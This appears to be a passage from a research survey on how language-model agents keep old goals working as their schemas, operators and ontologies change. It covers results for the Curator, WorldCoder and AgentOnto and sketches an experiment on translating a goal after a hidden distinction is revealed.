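Dai and colleagues call these figures backward transfer, which their appendix defines as a difference, but the figures are plain success rates. A system that fell from 0.90 to 0.61 would get the same score as one that rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Their graphs of success over time are more informative. On the BabyAI environment where the agent has to pick something up, WorldCoder's success rate fell from about 0.69 just after training to about 0.10 at the end, a backward transfer of −0.59. The Curator's success on earlier BabyAI environments held up, and its success at opening a red door rose. Dai and colleagues attribute the rise to the predicate `unlocked`, learned in the last environment, which made the preconditions of earlier operators more precise.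 On the second Zelda level, the Curator's success rate fell from about 0.49 to 0.43, a change too small to interpret with three seeds.

The Hoarder's results suggest that a learner can perform worse on old tasks if it keeps too many operators. The definitions of the old goals don't change, but the extra operators widen the planner's search, and some may be misleading. In environments that no system had trained on, the Hoarder succeeded 3% of the time in BabyAI and 6% in Zelda, compared with 47% and 48% for the Curator.

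Every system had a success rate below 15% on one of those new environments, where the task was to move one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. The language model had proposed only training goals that involved a single object or the agent's own state, such as holding a key. Even if it suggested a predicate for two objects being next to each other, no probe could show that the predicate was useful, so the Curator discarded it. This explanation may be incomplete, because the Curator did much better on another new environment that also involves relations between objects. Having to achieve two such relations at once may also have made the task harder.

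Dai and colleagues describe the results as "preliminary, directional evidence" and say more environments are needed. The absolute success rates are also modest, since even the Curator failed about four in ten attempts at BabyAI tasks it had already trained on.

### Why WorldCoder's reward code grows

WorldCoder, by Tang and colleagues, stores its goals as code. It writes one program, shared by all goals, that predicts the next state, and another that computes the reward for a given goal. The reward program doesn't cover new goals, so the language model adds a function for each one, using the functions for similar goals as a guide.

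Over the four BabyAI environments, the reward program grew from 6.2 to 20.4 kilobytes, while the prediction program stayed at about 5 kilobytes. Dai and colleagues explain that each new instruction needs its own reward function, and that deleting an old function would break the goal it was written for. The Curator's library, including the code for its predicates, grew from 6.7 to 9.2 kilobytes.

Keeping old goals adds only 20 kilobytes, or roughly 500 lines of code. Library learning could reduce this growth by naming any tests that many reward functions share, such as whether the agent is holding an object.

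Keeping the reward functions didn't keep WorldCoder's performance, however. The language model edits the prediction program in place to fit each new environment, and Dai and colleagues found that later edits broke predictions that earlier environments needed. A goal can therefore keep its definition while the agent loses the ability to achieve it. (They also ran WorldCoder with a different language model from the original, so its scores may not show the method at its best.)

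WorldCoder's reward functions can also be wrong, because its optimistic programs may contain guesses about what earns a reward. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to open a door with a key and might at first reward itself for touching the key. Experience can correct this later, but a function preserved before then would still contain the guess.

### Answers before and after an edit

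*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) tests whether correct answers stay correct after an edit. Its system answers questions about an organization's data using an ontology of entities, definitions of metrics and links to database columns. When confirmed feedback identifies a faulty entry, the system drafts an edit and runs two sets of checks. Correction checks are requests whose answers should change, and retention checks are requests whose answers should stay the same. The system adopts the edit only if it passes both. Unlike the Curator's score, this rule rejects any edit that fails the retention checks, but someone or something has to decide which answers should change.

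The published test used 22 pieces of feedback on an ontology for American air-quality data. It included 29 requests that the edits should correct, 29 that they should not affect, and 29 related requests that should benefit. Pan and colleagues define behavior preservation as the share of previously correct answers that are still correct after the update. AgentOnto preserved all 29 answers and got every request right in the other two groups. Two alternatives that gave the language model the feedback as text, without editing the ontology, preserved 89.3% and 86.2%.

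A baseline that never changed its ontology preserved only 22 of 29 answers (75.9%). It lost the other seven because the language model didn't reproduce them when it ran again. Without this baseline, a reader could easily blame losses of that size on an edit.

The baseline also makes AgentOnto's perfect score harder to interpret. If AgentOnto's answers had varied as much as the baseline's, and independently of one another, it would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of preserving all 29. Its answers were probably more stable for reasons unrelated to the edits, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of an edit. A better control would run the same system repeatedly with its old ontology, then with the new one. A perfect score on 29 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. These results cover half of the benchmark's 44 pieces of feedback, which come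 from two domains.

### Revealing a distinction after the goal is fixed

These tests show that old tasks can still succeed in familiar settings, but not that a goal still refers to the right things in untested cases. For example, a system that wrongly excluded carbon-14 from its definition of carbon would pass every test on samples without carbon-14. In BabyAI and Zelda, the environment's reward function also defines success from outside the library, so no edit to the library could change that definition.

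An experiment could test reference by hiding a distinction, fixing the goal, and then revealing the distinction. Suppose a simulated robot's schema has a type Stone, and its goal is to have as many Stones as possible in a yard. There are two kinds of stone, one of which dissolves in water, but they look and behave alike in dry weather. Before training, the experimenters record what the stones are for, without telling the robot. In half the runs, the stones are indoor ballast, so both kinds count. In the other half, they are for an outdoor wall, so the kind that dissolves doesn't count.

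The robot trains in dry weather. Then it rains, and some of the stones dissolve. The robot replaces Stone with two types, one for each kind, and has to translate its goal. If the yard contains three durable stones and two soluble ones, the right value is 5 for ballast and 3 for a wall. The experimenters could score the translation in four ways:

- how often the new goal returns a value at all
- how often it agrees with the old goal on dry-weather states
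- how often it matches the recorded purpose on states where the two purposes disagree
- how well the robot's plans serve the recorded purpose when it maximizes the new goal

The old goal counted soluble stones, so a correct translation for the wall must give a different result whenever the yard contains any.

The robot has the same evidence in both halves of the experiment. On a state where the purposes disagree, its new goal can match only one of them, so without more information it can't average more than 50% on the third score. A higher average would mean that information about the purpose had leaked to the robot. A language model might guess the purpose of real materials from what it has read, which is a reason to use invented ones. The experimenters could then let the robot ask one question and measure how much the score improves. A system that notices the ambiguity and asks about it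 should do better than one that picks a definition without asking.

*EvoSchema* (2026), a benchmark for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries, is a precedent for preparing the correct translations. It includes cases where tables split or merge. GPT-4 rewrites the reference queries to match the new tables, and five annotators with SQL experience review the complex cases. Each split copies the column that identifies the rows into all the new tables, so a query can join the pieces again. Splitting Stone is different because there is more than one reasonable translation, so the experimenters need a reference answer for each purpose.

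Experimenters would also need runs in which the schema never changes. If the robot repeated 76% of its earlier successes in those runs and 70% after a revision, the revision would account for a drop of about six percentage points. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, would take about 850 trials in each condition. And because experimenters can only hide distinctions they know about, they would have to repeat the test with many distinctions to estimate how often a system mistranslates its goal.
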